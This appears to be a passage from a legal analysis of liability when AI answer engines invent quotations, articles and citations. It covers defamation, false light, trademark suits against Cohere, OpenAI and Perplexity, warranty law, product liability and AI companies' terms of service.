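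The companies could reasonably argue that someone who had read the SEC's release and the judgment would think no better of Grybniak than someone who had read the AI answers. The SEC called the token sale "misleading" in the release's headline, and the judgment Grybniak accepted bars him from violating two provisions on misleading investors, as well as the registration rules. The judgment also treats the SEC's allegations as true and admitted, though only for deciding whether he could escape the penalty through bankruptcy.

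That argument works better for the first answer than for Grok's. Someone who accepts such a judgment has arguably been "held responsible" for misrepresentations. But "securities fraud" suggests deliberate dishonesty, and Grybniak points out in his complaint that a person can violate both provisions through negligence. No court found that he had violated them, even negligently. If a judge agrees that the difference is material, the fair report privilege will not protect Grok's answer, because the record contains no finding of fraud.

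The companies might also cite Time v. Pape (1971), which the Court discussed in Masson. *Time* magazine had quoted a government commission's account of police brutality but left out that the account came from allegations in a civil complaint. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because the commission's report was unclear about whether the commission believed the account. That precedent concerns actual malice, so it would matter less if Grybniak is a private figure. It also depends on the source being ambiguous, but the SEC's release is clear about what the court decided.

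Damages may be the larger obstacle. Accurate reports that the SEC had accused Grybniak of fraud and that he paid a six-figure penalty would already have put off many investors and employers. In Masson, the Court let states decide whether a false statement is actionable when it adds little to the harm from the rest of a publication. Neither of Grybniak's suits appears to have produced a reported ruling by early December 2026.

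### False words that do no damage

An engine might invent a quotation in which a real doctor praises a popular diet. Few people would think less of the doctor, so a defamation claim would fail. American law offers three other claims, but none fits well.

**False light** is a privacy claim against someone who gives the public a false and highly offensive impression of a person, even if it does not harm their reputation. In Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing (1974), a reporter wrote about a family whose father had died in a bridge collapse. He described the widow's mood and expression as though he had met her, but she had not been at home when he visited. The Supreme Court reinstated a jury's verdict in her favour.

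An invented interview with a grieving relative could be offensive enough to support a false light claim, but falsely attributing polite praise for a diet to someone is unlikely to be. The claim also requires wide publicity, so an answer to one user would not qualify, while an AI Overview shown to thousands might. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it. Several states, including New York, Texas and Minnesota, do not recognise the claim. Where it exists, a disclaimer matters much as it does in defamation, because both claims depend on what readers would believe.

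**False endorsement** is a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute that publishers can also use when an engine puts their name on invented work. It covers commercial uses of a person's name that are likely to make people think the person sponsors or approves of a product. If an engine answers a shopping question with an invented recommendation from the doctor and a link to buy the diet plan, the doctor has an argument, especially if the company earns money from the sale. The claim is weak if nothing is for sale, and it works best for people whose names already have commercial value.

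The plaintiff does not have to prove that the company knew the endorsement was false. A disclaimer can matter, because the issue is whether consumers are likely to be confused, but only if it addresses the endorsement. A statement such as "The doctor has no connection with this product" might prevent confusion, while a general warning about AI mistakes probably would not.

The **right of publicity**, which varies from state to state, lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. California's statute covers knowing use in products or advertising, with an exception for news and public affairs. Courts usually allow a work that informs the public to name real people, and an AI company would argue that its answers also inform the public. An advertisement using praise falsely attributed to the doctor would be much easier to challenge. A disclaimer makes little difference,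 because using someone's name without permission can infringe the right even if nobody is misled.

Plaintiffs have begun to use this right against AI companies, mainly over images. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes a proposed class action over sexualised images that combines a claim under this right with defamation, negligence and several other claims. It is easier to argue that a company took something from a person when its AI fakes their image than when it makes up a quote.

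### The British right against false attribution

Under section 84 of Britain's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, a person has the right not to have a literary work "falsely attributed to him as author". The attribution can be express or implied, and the person does not have to show damage to their reputation. The right lasts for 20 years after the person's death, whereas nobody can sue for defaming the dead.

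The main limit of section 84 is that it applies only to works. It could apply if an engine produced a whole opinion column and presented it as the doctor's. A single invented sentence is probably too short to count as a literary work, so the right would not cover most false quotations. Nor would it help the newspaper if the engine named it only as the publisher.

The required state of mind depends on how the falsely attributed work reaches people. Someone who issues copies to the public can infringe the right without knowing that the attribution is false. An online service is more naturally described as communicating the work to the public, which infringes the right only if the company knows or has "reason to believe" that the attribution is false. Once the doctor had complained, the company would have that reason if the engine produced the same column again. The company could still argue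 that an answer to one user's question is not a communication to the public.

An English case from 1998 suggests that small disclaimers would not help much. The *Evening Standard* had published a spoof diary under the name and photograph of Alan Clark, a politician known for his real diaries. An introduction named the journalist who had written it and explained that he was imagining Clark's thoughts. Clark won because the judge found that many readers would still be misled. The judge held that a correction has to be about as prominent and clear as the false attribution. Readers of a column with the doctor's name at the top learn far less from a notice about possible mistakes than the *Standard*'s readers could learn from that introduction.

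## What can a publisher do when an invented article carries its name?

In the doctor's case, the false accusation is about the doctor, so a reader who believes the story may even admire the newspaper for breaking it. The harm to the newspaper comes when readers learn that the story was false and blame the paper. American publishers have mostly brought this complaint under trademark law. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York let a group of them pursue such a claim against the AI company Cohere, which had allegedly put their names on articles that its model made up.

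### Why defamation is a poor fit

A publisher suing for defamation needs a false statement that would damage its reputation. The Munich publishers had one, because Google's Overview called their business dubious. An invented article about a storm or a football match contains no criticism of the newspaper whose name it carries. The newspaper could argue that the attribution makes it look careless, but only readers who know the story is false would think so, and some of them would blame the AI instead. A well-known newspaper would probably also have to prove actual malice.

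A related claim, injurious falsehood, covers false statements that damage a business without defaming it. A publisher must generally prove malice and specific losses, such as advertisers who left because of the statement. Few publishers could trace a lost subscription to one chatbot answer.

Trademark law has a simpler test, which is whether people are likely to be confused about who made or approved something. The publisher does not have to show that the article was insulting or even inaccurate, and it can get an injunction without proving fault. In Romag Fasteners v. Fossil (2020), the Supreme Court held that a trademark owner can recover an infringer's profits without proving that the infringement was wilful, although wilfulness still matters. Section 230 is also less of an obstacle because it expressly exempts intellectual property law.

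### False designation of origin

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act lets a business sue anyone whose use of a name in commerce is likely to confuse people about the "origin, sponsorship, or approval" of goods or services. Judge Colleen McMahon explained in the Cohere ruling, *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2025), that the plaintiff must show that it owns a valid mark, that the defendant used the mark in commerce without consent, and that consumers are likely to be confused. The same test applies to infringement of a registered trademark, a separate claim under section 32.

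**Use in commerce** is easy to show when a company prints a brand on a box. For services, the Act requires the defendant to use or display the mark in selling or advertising them. Federal courts in New York ask whether consumers saw the mark in connection with a commercial transaction.

**Likelihood of confusion** usually depends on eight factors from a 1961 case, Polaroid v. Polarad. They include how well known the mark is, how similar the two marks are, how closely the products compete, and how careful the buyers are. Evidence that someone was actually confused helps, but the plaintiff can win without it.

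**Nominative fair use** allows a company to use another's trademark to refer to the trademark's owner. For example, a shop can advertise genuine second-hand Chanel bags as Chanel if it does not imply a partnership with Chanel. Likewise, an answer engine can name the *Guardian* as a source if it cites the newspaper accurately and does not imply a partnership with it.

Trademark law also limits claims about authorship. In Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), a company had copied an out-of-copyright television series about the Second World War and sold edited videos of it as its own work. Fox argued that the company had misled the public about the videos' origin by leaving out the real makers. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical product on sale, not the author of the ideas or words in it. Otherwise, trademark law would give authors a kind of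 copyright that never expired.

### Dilution

A publisher with a very well-known name can also sue for dilution, which does not require confusion. The publisher must show that its mark is famous, that the defendant began using the mark in commerce after it became famous, and that the use is likely to weaken it. A use can weaken a mark through "blurring", which makes the name less distinctive, or "tarnishment", which damages its reputation, for example by associating it with shoddy work. A newspaper that finds its name on invented stories would mainly complain of tarnishment.

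The Act counts a mark as famous only if the general American public widely recognises it, so a respected medical journal or small-town paper would probably not qualify. The Act also exempts news reporting, noncommercial use and nominative fair use. A successful plaintiff normally gets only an injunction, unless the defendant acted wilfully.

### The invented *Guardian* article

The Canadian company Cohere sells language models called Command, mainly to businesses. Users of its chat service can switch retrieval on or off. Fourteen companies, including Advance Local Media and the publishers of the *Guardian*, *Forbes*, Politico and the *Los Angeles Times*, sued Cohere in February 2025. In Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025), they allege that Command copies their articles when retrieval is on and often invents articles when it is off.

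The publishers' main example began with a request for a real *Guardian* article from October 2024 about survivors of the Nova music festival massacre in Israel returning to the site a year later. With retrieval off, Command replied instead with text about the 2020 shootings in Nova Scotia, Canada. It presented this as an excerpt from an article "published on June 29 2022 in The Guardian by Luke Harding".

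The invented article describes a man called Tom Bagley returning to the scene and quotes him: "The pain will never leave." Bagley was one of the people murdered in Nova Scotia, and the quotation came from the real article about the festival. Command then offered to continue the article.

The publishers allege that Cohere does not tell users when it has attributed an invented text to a newspaper. They also allege that Cohere knows about these hallucinations and could program the model to prevent them.

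### Why Cohere's defences failed

Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims and parts of the copyright claims. McMahon refused on 13 November 2025.

Cohere argued that it had not used the publishers' names in commerce, because customers pay for access to a model, whatever it writes, and each answer goes to only one user. McMahon found it sufficient that Command displayed the names in a free online trial, which Cohere offers to win paying customers. She also accepted that a user who trusts a fake article has less reason to visit the publisher's own site. Cohere objected that the publishers' examples came from their own investigators and did not show any use of the names with a real customer. McMahon replied that an investigator's experience can support a claim at this stage.

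Cohere also pointed out that the publishers had not identified anyone who was confused. McMahon held that they did not have to identify anyone or go through the Polaroid factors, because the names in the answers were identical to their trademarks. She added that confusion was especially likely because publishers have announced licensing deals with other AI companies. Advance Local Media's *Publishers' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives the example of Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider and allows OpenAI to include its articles in ChatGPT's answers. A Cohere user could easily assume that Cohere had a similar deal.

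The argument about identical names is less convincing than the one about licensing. Readers are confused because the engine presents the text as something the newspaper published. The name alone cannot confuse them, since a correct citation contains exactly the same name.

Cohere's best argument was nominative fair use, meaning that Command used the names only to identify what the user had asked for. The publishers answered that, by this logic, anyone could put the Chanel name on a bag Chanel did not make, and McMahon agreed. The publishers also compared two replies to a request for an article from the *Fort Worth Star-Telegram*. They would not have objected to "Cohere does not have access to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram article you requested". Command instead wrote, "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram," and made one up. Both replies need the newspaper's name, but only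 the second passes off Cohere's text as the newspaper's. McMahon doubted that nominative fair use could cover this, but left the final decision until the facts are known.

Finally, Cohere cited Dastar and argued that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as a model's answers. McMahon read Dastar as barring only claims that a defendant sold the plaintiff's work as its own, which lawyers call reverse passing off. The publishers alleged the opposite, that Cohere had presented its own work as theirs, which she called "a classic passing-off claim".

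Cohere has since filed its answer to the complaint, and the publishers still have to prove their allegations. Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their policies on using AI in their own newsrooms. Cohere may use these policies to question whether a newspaper's name still guarantees human reporting. The case has not yet produced a ruling based on evidence, as motions for summary judgment are not due until 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026).

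### The dilution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, mainly for copyright infringement but also for trademark dilution. IPWatchdog's *New York Times Takes on OpenAI, Microsoft* (2024) describes several examples from the suit. Microsoft's Bing Chat allegedly added an invented paragraph to a real *Times* article, with quotations from Steve Forbes's daughter Moira that appear nowhere in the article or online. It also allegedly listed 15 heart-healthy foods when asked for those in another article, which mentioned only three of them. The *Times* also cites a made-up headline linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma.

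The *New York Daily News* and seven regional papers brought a similar suit in 2024. In one of their examples, a chatbot claimed that the *Denver Post* had published research showing that smoking could cure asthma. In another, ChatGPT claimed that the *Chicago Tribune* had recommended an infant lounger that the manufacturer had recalled after babies died. A parent who followed that advice and later learned of the recall would have good reason to be angry with the *Tribune*.

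IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the Daily News papers' dilution claims. He accepted their allegations of fame, which included long publication histories, millions of readers and many awards. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) notes that he dismissed the newspapers' unfair competition claims in the same ruling.

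The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) dismissed the newspapers' free-riding claim partly because the chatbots had named their sources. In this area of law, free-riding means selling someone else's reporting as your own. The court found that this did not describe answers to prompts that asked for a particular article by title. Most of the answers also repeated the title. Naming the newspaper therefore helped the companies when the text was real, but it is the basis of the dilution claim when the text is invented.

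A later decision shows that a trademark dilution claim can be dismissed because of how the complaint is worded. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had diluted seven of its trademarks. In *Opinion & Order*, issued on 15 December 2025, Stein (2025) let the claim continue for Mashable but dismissed it for CNET, IGN and four others. Mashable had 12.9 million visitors a month, fewer than the 23.9 million of at least one of the other brands. But Ziff Davis had specifically alleged that Mashable operated and became famous under its trademark. For the other six, it had described the publications as famous without connecting their fame to the trademarks.

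None of these rulings decides whether hallucinations tarnish a newspaper's name. Microsoft has since asked for judgment in its favour, arguing that training its Copilot model on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. Winning that argument would not end the dilution claims, because copyright fair use is not a defence to them.

### The suits against Perplexity

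Perplexity always presents itself as an answer engine with sources, so the suits against it are closer to the doctor's case than the suit against Cohere is. The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, sued Perplexity in October 2024 for copyright infringement, false designation of origin and dilution. In one of their examples, Perplexity reproduced two paragraphs of a *Post* article about a dispute over online speech and added five that the *Post* had never published. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but she ruled on where the publishers could sue, not on false attribution.

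Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025. According to *Citation frustration*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, they object to wrong citations next to their brands, incomplete versions of their entries, and logos and source panels that imply they approve of the answer. The firm's follow-up, *Citation frustration part II*, points out that such a claim could succeed even if the AI company had a licence to train on the publisher's work. *The New York Times* made similar allegations when it sued Perplexity in December 2025.

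The complaint about incomplete entries has a precedent in Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies (1976), in which Monty Python sued ABC for cutting 24 minutes out of 90 minutes of its programmes. A federal appeals court held that presenting the mangled version as Monty Python's work could violate the Lanham Act. Adding five paragraphs to a newspaper article misrepresents the newspaper in much the same way. But Gilliam predates Dastar, and Perplexity could argue that it no longer applies to questions of authorship.

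Perplexity has also told the court in CNN's copyright suit that it cannot be liable for its answer engine's automated responses, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. That argument is weaker in trademark law, where a company can infringe without intending to.

### Similar claims in Britain, Japan and India

In the closest British case, Getty Images sued Stability AI because its image generator sometimes produced pictures with a Getty or iStock watermark. Barry Sookman's *Trademark infringement and AI* (2025) reports that the High Court in London held that Stability AI could be liable for the watermarks even though they appeared in response to users' prompts. A watermark on a synthetic photograph has much the same effect as a newspaper's name on an invented article, since both indicate who supplied the work. However, Getty's victory was limited to some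 of the watermarks, from older versions of the model, and the court rejected its claim of damage to its reputation.

By contrast, the court in the Berlin perfume decision found that Google had not used the brands in its own commercial communication. The outcomes may differ because Google named perfumes that other websites really were imitating, while Stability AI's model put Getty's mark on pictures that did not come from Getty.

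In Japan, the newspapers *Nikkei* and *Asahi Shimbun* jointly sued Perplexity in August 2025. Among other claims, they allege that Perplexity named them as sources for incorrect information, which damaged their credibility and violated the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. *Yomiuri Shimbun*, which had sued earlier that month, focused on copying and lost traffic.

The Indian news agency ANI accuses OpenAI of attributing fabricated stories to it and infringing its copyright. But of the four questions the Delhi High Court set out in November 2024, three were about copyright and the fourth was whether an Indian court could hear the case. A ruling on those questions could settle a great deal about training data and leave the issue of invented articles undecided.

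### The case for the developers

Cohere may do better once there is evidence. The publishers will have to show that an appreciable number of ordinary users are likely to be confused, and Cohere may be able to show from its records that hardly anyone switches off retrieval and then asks for a newspaper article by title. Its customers are mostly businesses, whose staff may understand that a model without retrieval cannot look anything up. The publishers respond that infringement does not have to be frequent and that business employees read the news too.

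Dastar also gives developers a better argument than the one McMahon rejected. Chatbot users know that the chatbot's owner supplied the text. If they believe the invented *Guardian* article is real, they are wrong about who wrote it, and Dastar held that "origin" does not mean authorship. Another judge of the same New York court read that rule broadly in Antidote International Films v. Bloomsbury (2006). A film company had bought the rights to a novel by "JT LeRoy", who turned out not to exist, and the judge dismissed its Lanham Act claim over the false author's name.

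But readers take the *Guardian*'s name on an article to mean that the newspaper not only wrote the article but also checked it and stands behind it. Section 43(a) covers confusion about sponsorship and approval as well as origin, so the publishers should have an answer to Dastar when an engine presents an entire article as theirs.

A publisher would have more trouble bringing a trademark claim over an ordinary false citation. If an answer engine states in its own words that a regulator fined a doctor, and puts a newspaper's name after the sentence, it misleads readers about what the newspaper reported, but they do not think the newspaper wrote or approved the answer. If that were enough for trademark infringement, a magazine that misreported a *Guardian* story would infringe the *Guardian*'s trademark, and every dispute about a source would become a trademark case. Developers could reasonably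 add that an engine cannot cite newspapers without using their names.

This argument probably defeats most trademark claims over a single unsupported sentence, but it does not justify inventing a whole article. The outcome is harder to predict for answers in between, such as the *Post* article with five extra paragraphs. Apple's AI news summaries, which Apple suspended in January 2025, showed false headlines under the BBC's name. Those headlines also come close to passing off, because readers would naturally take them to be the BBC's own.

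### Does a disclaimer remove the confusion?

Courts in trademark cases ask whether a disclaimer actually stops consumers from being confused.

A disclaimer sometimes helps a company that uses a publisher's name. In Consumers Union v. General Signal (1983), the publisher of *Consumer Reports* objected to a vacuum cleaner company quoting the magazine's favourable review in its advertisements. The advertisements included a disclaimer that *Consumer Reports* was not affiliated with the company and did not endorse products. The federal appeals court for New York lifted an injunction against the advertisements and described disclaimers as a favoured way of reducing confusion about sponsorship. However, the quotation was genuine, and the disclaimer addressed the specific misunderstanding that worried the publisher.

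The same court was more sceptical of disclaimers in Home Box Office v. Showtime (1987). Showtime had used HBO's name in slogans suggesting that the two rival television channels had joined forces, and it relied on disclaimers to correct that impression. The court cited research that short disclaimers often fail and held that Showtime had a heavy burden to produce evidence that its disclaimers significantly reduced confusion. The decision binds the trial judges hearing the suits against Cohere, Perplexity and OpenAI.

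A disclaimer such as "AI responses may include mistakes" would probably not meet that burden, because it warns about accuracy, while the confusion is about who published the article. The court in Gilliam doubted that a few words on screen could undo the impression left by the edited programmes, partly because viewers could not compare them with the originals. Users of an answer engine can sometimes follow a link to the original, but when the article is invented there is no original to check.

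A company could test its notice with a survey, as both sides in trademark cases often do. Researchers could show one group the invented article with the notice and another group the article without it, then ask both who had published it. If nearly as many people named the *Guardian* in the first group as in the second, the notice would have failed. That seems the likelier result, since warning labels did little to change people's trust in chatbots in earlier experiments.

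The notice "AI wrote this text, and the *Guardian* did not publish it" would work much better if it appeared above the article. But a company that can tell when to display it can also have its model decline the request, as the publishers suggested in the *Star-Telegram* example.

Even a notice that removed all confusion might not defeat a dilution claim, because the Lanham Act protects famous marks whether or not anyone is confused. The company would have to argue that readers who know an AI wrote the article will not think less of the newspaper. A general warning that the AI can make mistakes does little to support that argument, since many adults in the BBC's survey research said errors in an AI summary would lower their trust in the news source.

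## Does an answer engine promise its users that its citations are accurate?

Unlike the doctor and the newspaper, the user who cancelled the contract with the doctor usually has a contract with the company behind the answer engine. American law adds promises about quality, called implied warranties, to many contracts, and it also enforces the promises that sellers make in words, called express warranties. An answer that credits a newspaper with a story it never ran would seem to break any promise of accuracy. But most warranty law concerns goods rather than information, and AI companies' terms of service exclude nearly every warranty.

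### The warranties that come with a sale

Every state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on the sale of goods. Under section 2-314, a merchant who regularly sells a kind of goods promises that they are "merchantable", which mainly means fit for their ordinary uses. A kettle, for example, has to boil water. If it doesn't, the buyer can recover without proving that the maker was careless.

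People ordinarily use an answer engine to learn facts and see where they came from, so false citations could make it unmerchantable. But merchantable goods only have to be of acceptable quality for their trade. If every answer engine misattributes some claims, a company could argue that its own is merchantable because its error rate is typical.

Section 2-315 adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. It applies if the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose them. A user who writes "I am deciding whether to keep my contract with this doctor" has clearly stated a purpose. But the seller must have reason to know the purpose when the parties make their contract, and most users accept the terms of service long before they ask such a question.

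Under section 2-313, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them or describing them, if the statement becomes part of the "basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. General praise, such as calling a product excellent, does not create a warranty.

### Is an answer a sale of goods?

Goods are movable things, and a sale transfers ownership of them for a price. In Advent Systems v. Unisys (1991), a federal appeals court held that software can be goods. It compared a program to a professor's lecture, which is not a good when spoken but becomes one when printed in a book.

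That reasoning suited programs sold on disks. A ChatGPT user receives no copy of the model. OpenAI runs it on its own computers and sends back text, which is closer to the lecture than to the book. Courts have often treated access to hosted software as a service because the user receives no copy. OpenAI does assign users whatever rights it has in the output, so a user could argue that it transfers ownership of something, but those are rights in a text, and the UCC requires a movable thing.

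Free services raise a further problem, since a sale needs a price. The UCC allows payment "in money or otherwise", so a user could argue that they pay Google with personal data and attention to advertisements. Even if a court accepted this, the user would have to show that Google had sold them goods.

The warranty argument is stronger when the engine comes with a device. A phone is clearly goods, and under amendments to the UCC that many states have adopted since 2022, Article 2 can apply to a mixed transaction if it is mainly a sale of goods. Someone who bought an iPhone partly for its AI features might have had a warranty claim over Apple's false news summaries, while a person reading an AI Overview in a web browser would not.

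If an answer engine is a service, the user still has some protection, because courts in many states imply a promise to perform services with reasonable care. The user would have to prove carelessness, using much the same evidence about available checks that the doctor would need in a negligence claim.

### Is the fault in the software or in the information?

Even a buyer of goods may have no warranty for the information in them. In Cardozo v. True (1977), a Florida woman following a cookbook recipe tasted a raw slice of a plant that is poisonous uncooked. She sued the bookseller, and a state appeals court held that the implied warranty covered the physical book, such as its printing and binding, but not the author's ideas.

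Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991) is the best-known decision of this kind. Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher for product liability, breach of warranty, negligence and misrepresentation, and lost on every claim. The federal appeals court reasoned that product liability law deals with tangible things and that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. It also held that publishers have no duty to investigate the accuracy of their books.

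Courts had been much stricter with the makers of aeronautical charts. In Saloomey v. Jeppesen (1983), a chart wrongly showed a complete instrument landing system at a West Virginia airport, and a plane using the chart crashed. In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), the chart's flawed landing procedure came from the US government. Both courts held the publisher, Jeppesen, liable because they considered its charts products. The judges in Winter explained the difference by likening a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

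An AI answer about a doctor is more like the mushroom guide, since it is prose that the reader has to interpret and judge. A citation is more like the chart, because it directs the reader to a particular place. If the link leads to a page that never existed, the user can fairly say that a tool has failed, regardless of what the answer said about the doctor.

A real link is harder to classify when the linked page does not contain the claim it is cited for. The user would call this a fault in the software that attaches sources to sentences. The company would reply that the fault lies in what the words mean, because nobody can tell the citation is wrong without reading both texts. This argument is fairly strong for a loose paraphrase but weak for an invented quotation, which a simple text search would have exposed.

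### Have courts treated chatbots as products?

Courts drew a similar line between software and its content before chatbots. The Dispatch, an American political magazine, explains that courts refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* or the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* as products when plaintiffs blamed the ideas in the games for a death. In later suits over the Lyft and Grindr apps, courts separated an app's design from its expressive content.

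Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, applied that distinction to a chatbot on 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her teenage son, who had become attached to its chatbots, died by suicide. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents the ruling as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to apply product liability to software. The case has since settled, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*, so no appeal court will review the ruling.

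Garcia is of limited help to the misled user. A false sentence about a doctor is an expression within the app, and Conway excluded those. A missing citation check is part of the design, but so is almost anything that affects what a model writes. If plaintiffs could turn every false sentence into a design defect by naming a check that would have caught it, the exclusion would have very little effect. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) still predicts that plaintiffs will try this, by arguing that a system is defective if it predictably generates harmful falsehoods.

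California may provide the next important ruling. In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the cases do not concern hallucinated facts, and that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service" rather than a product. If the court agrees with OpenAI, strict product liability will not apply. No ruling on this point appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

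In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive features that harmed young users. But the jury found them negligent, and *The platform is the product*, a SCOCAblog commentary on California law, still treats it as undecided whether such features are products.

Even if an answer engine counted as a product, strict product liability would not help the user in the doctor's case much. It generally covers injuries and damage to other property, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law. That user cancelled a contract and lost only money, so has to rely on a promise or on the rules about careless statements. Strict liability would be more useful to someone like the Florida pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, who alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

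### A warranty written for information

One American statute, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), does contain a warranty for information. Its drafters had first planned this 1999 model law as a new part of the UCC. Critics thought it favoured software companies, and only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. A few other states passed laws to protect their residents from it.

UCITA avoids the question of whether an answer engine counts as goods, because it covers contracts for online access to another company's computer system. It also explicitly separates software from information. In the Code of Virginia, a "computer program" does not include "separately identifiable informational content", and the warranty of merchantability for programs does not extend to such content.

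Section 404 fills part of that gap. Virginia's version appears in the Code of Virginia's *Warranty and obligations concerning noninterference and noninfringement*, which sets out all of the Act's warranties. A merchant who provides information to a customer "in a special relationship of reliance" promises that the information contains no inaccuracy caused by the merchant's failure to take reasonable care. The merchant does not promise that the information is correct, so the user would have no claim if the engine's operator had used every reasonable check and the false citation still got through.

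The user would first have to prove the special relationship. If the user had hired a consultant to investigate the doctor, they would clearly have one. An answer engine responds to the user's own question, often after a long conversation, but it does the same for millions of strangers on standard terms. A court would probably require something more, such as a company selling hospitals a research tool for checking doctors' records.

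The warranty does not cover "published informational content", which roughly means material, such as a newspaper, that a company makes available to many people in substantially the same form. A chatbot's reply to one person probably falls outside this exception, since nobody else may receive the same text. An AI Overview that thousands of people see after typing the same search is closer to a newspaper, so Google would have a good argument that the exception applies.

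Another exception covers a company that acts as a conduit, or provides only editorial services, for information that "can be identified as that of a third person". This could protect an engine that displays an excerpt from a newspaper, but it should not protect one that invents a story and attributes it to the newspaper. The user would identify that story as the newspaper's only because of the company's false citation, and it would be strange if that citation let the company escape a warranty of accuracy.

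Virginia also has an exemption for free software, but it would not cover the free versions of ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews. It applies only to programs whose supplier neither seeks a profit from distributing them nor acts for commercial gain in controlling their use. Even where it applies, it removes the warranties on programs and on infringement, but not the one on informational content.

A company can exclude the section 404 warranty in writing just by mentioning "accuracy" or using similar language, and the phrase "as is" normally works too. Virginia even lets the company disclaim its duty of care here, although UCITA generally restricts such disclaimers. Section 404 is a useful model for a duty of accuracy, but because companies can exclude it so easily, it gives users almost no protection at present.

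### What the terms of service exclude

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclaim any promise of accuracy to their users. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, the company provides its services "as is" and does not warrant that they will be "uninterrupted, accurate or error free". Users also agree not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 30 July, give no warranty about the "accuracy, reliability, availability, or ability to meet your needs" of its services.

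Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also excludes any warranty of accuracy. Users acknowledge that outputs may contain "material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate" because of their detail or specificity. This describes invented citations well and is a much more informative warning than "AI responses may include mistakes". Users also agree not to rely on any output without independently confirming it.

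These exclusions are very likely to be effective against implied warranties. The rule is in UCC section 2-316, which Minnesota has enacted in its statutes as *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*. To exclude the warranty of merchantability, a seller has to mention merchantability and, in a written contract, make the wording conspicuous. A seller can instead exclude all implied warranties with a phrase such as "as is", unless the circumstances suggest that the buyer would not understand it that way. All three companies do both and print their exclusions in capital letters.

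The one-line notice under an answer would probably not be enough by itself. It does not mention merchantability, and warning buyers that a product may contain mistakes is different from telling them that they bear the risk of those mistakes. Some notices are also hard to find. Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* quotes a critic who worries that people will stop reading before they click "Show more", where a health disclaimer might appear.

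A user might argue that they never agreed to the terms. Google says that anyone who uses its services accepts them, whether or not they are signed in. But in Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), a federal appeals court refused to bind a customer to terms that the retailer had merely linked at the bottom of its web pages. Someone who searches Google without an account may never have seen its terms. However, a user who proves that there was no agreement loses the warranty along with the exclusion, because warranties also depend on a contract. The argument could still help in a negligence claim, because the terms' limits on damages would no longer apply.

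OpenAI caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Google's cap is $200 or 12 months' fees, and Anthropic's is $100 or six months' payments. All three also exclude indirect or consequential losses, which would include the money the user owes the doctor. The UCC generally allows sellers to exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, and courts are more willing to uphold this for financial losses than for personal injuries. Even with a valid warranty, the user might recover little more than a few months of subscription fees.

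ChatGPT users also could not easily combine many small claims. Unless they opt out within 30 days, they agree to take most disputes to private arbitration. They also agree not to bring class actions.

OpenAI's terms give it another argument against the user in the doctor's case. They forbid users to base a decision about someone on ChatGPT's output if the decision could have a "legal or material impact" on that person, as employment, insurance and medical decisions can. The user broke this rule by cancelling the doctor's contract, and OpenAI can fairly say that it told users not to do this. But people usually look up a doctor because they have a decision to make, so the rule forbids one of the most natural uses of an answer engine.

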